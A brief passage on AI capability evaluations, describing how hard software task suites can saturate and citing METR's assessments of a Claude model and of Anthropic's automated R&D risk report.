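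Tests can also become too easy to show what a model cannot do, even when it still has limits. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's capabilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. An evaluator who relies on inability needs tasks that the model still fails, and has to prepare harder ones before the model passes them all.

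The margin may already have been small for the automation of AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
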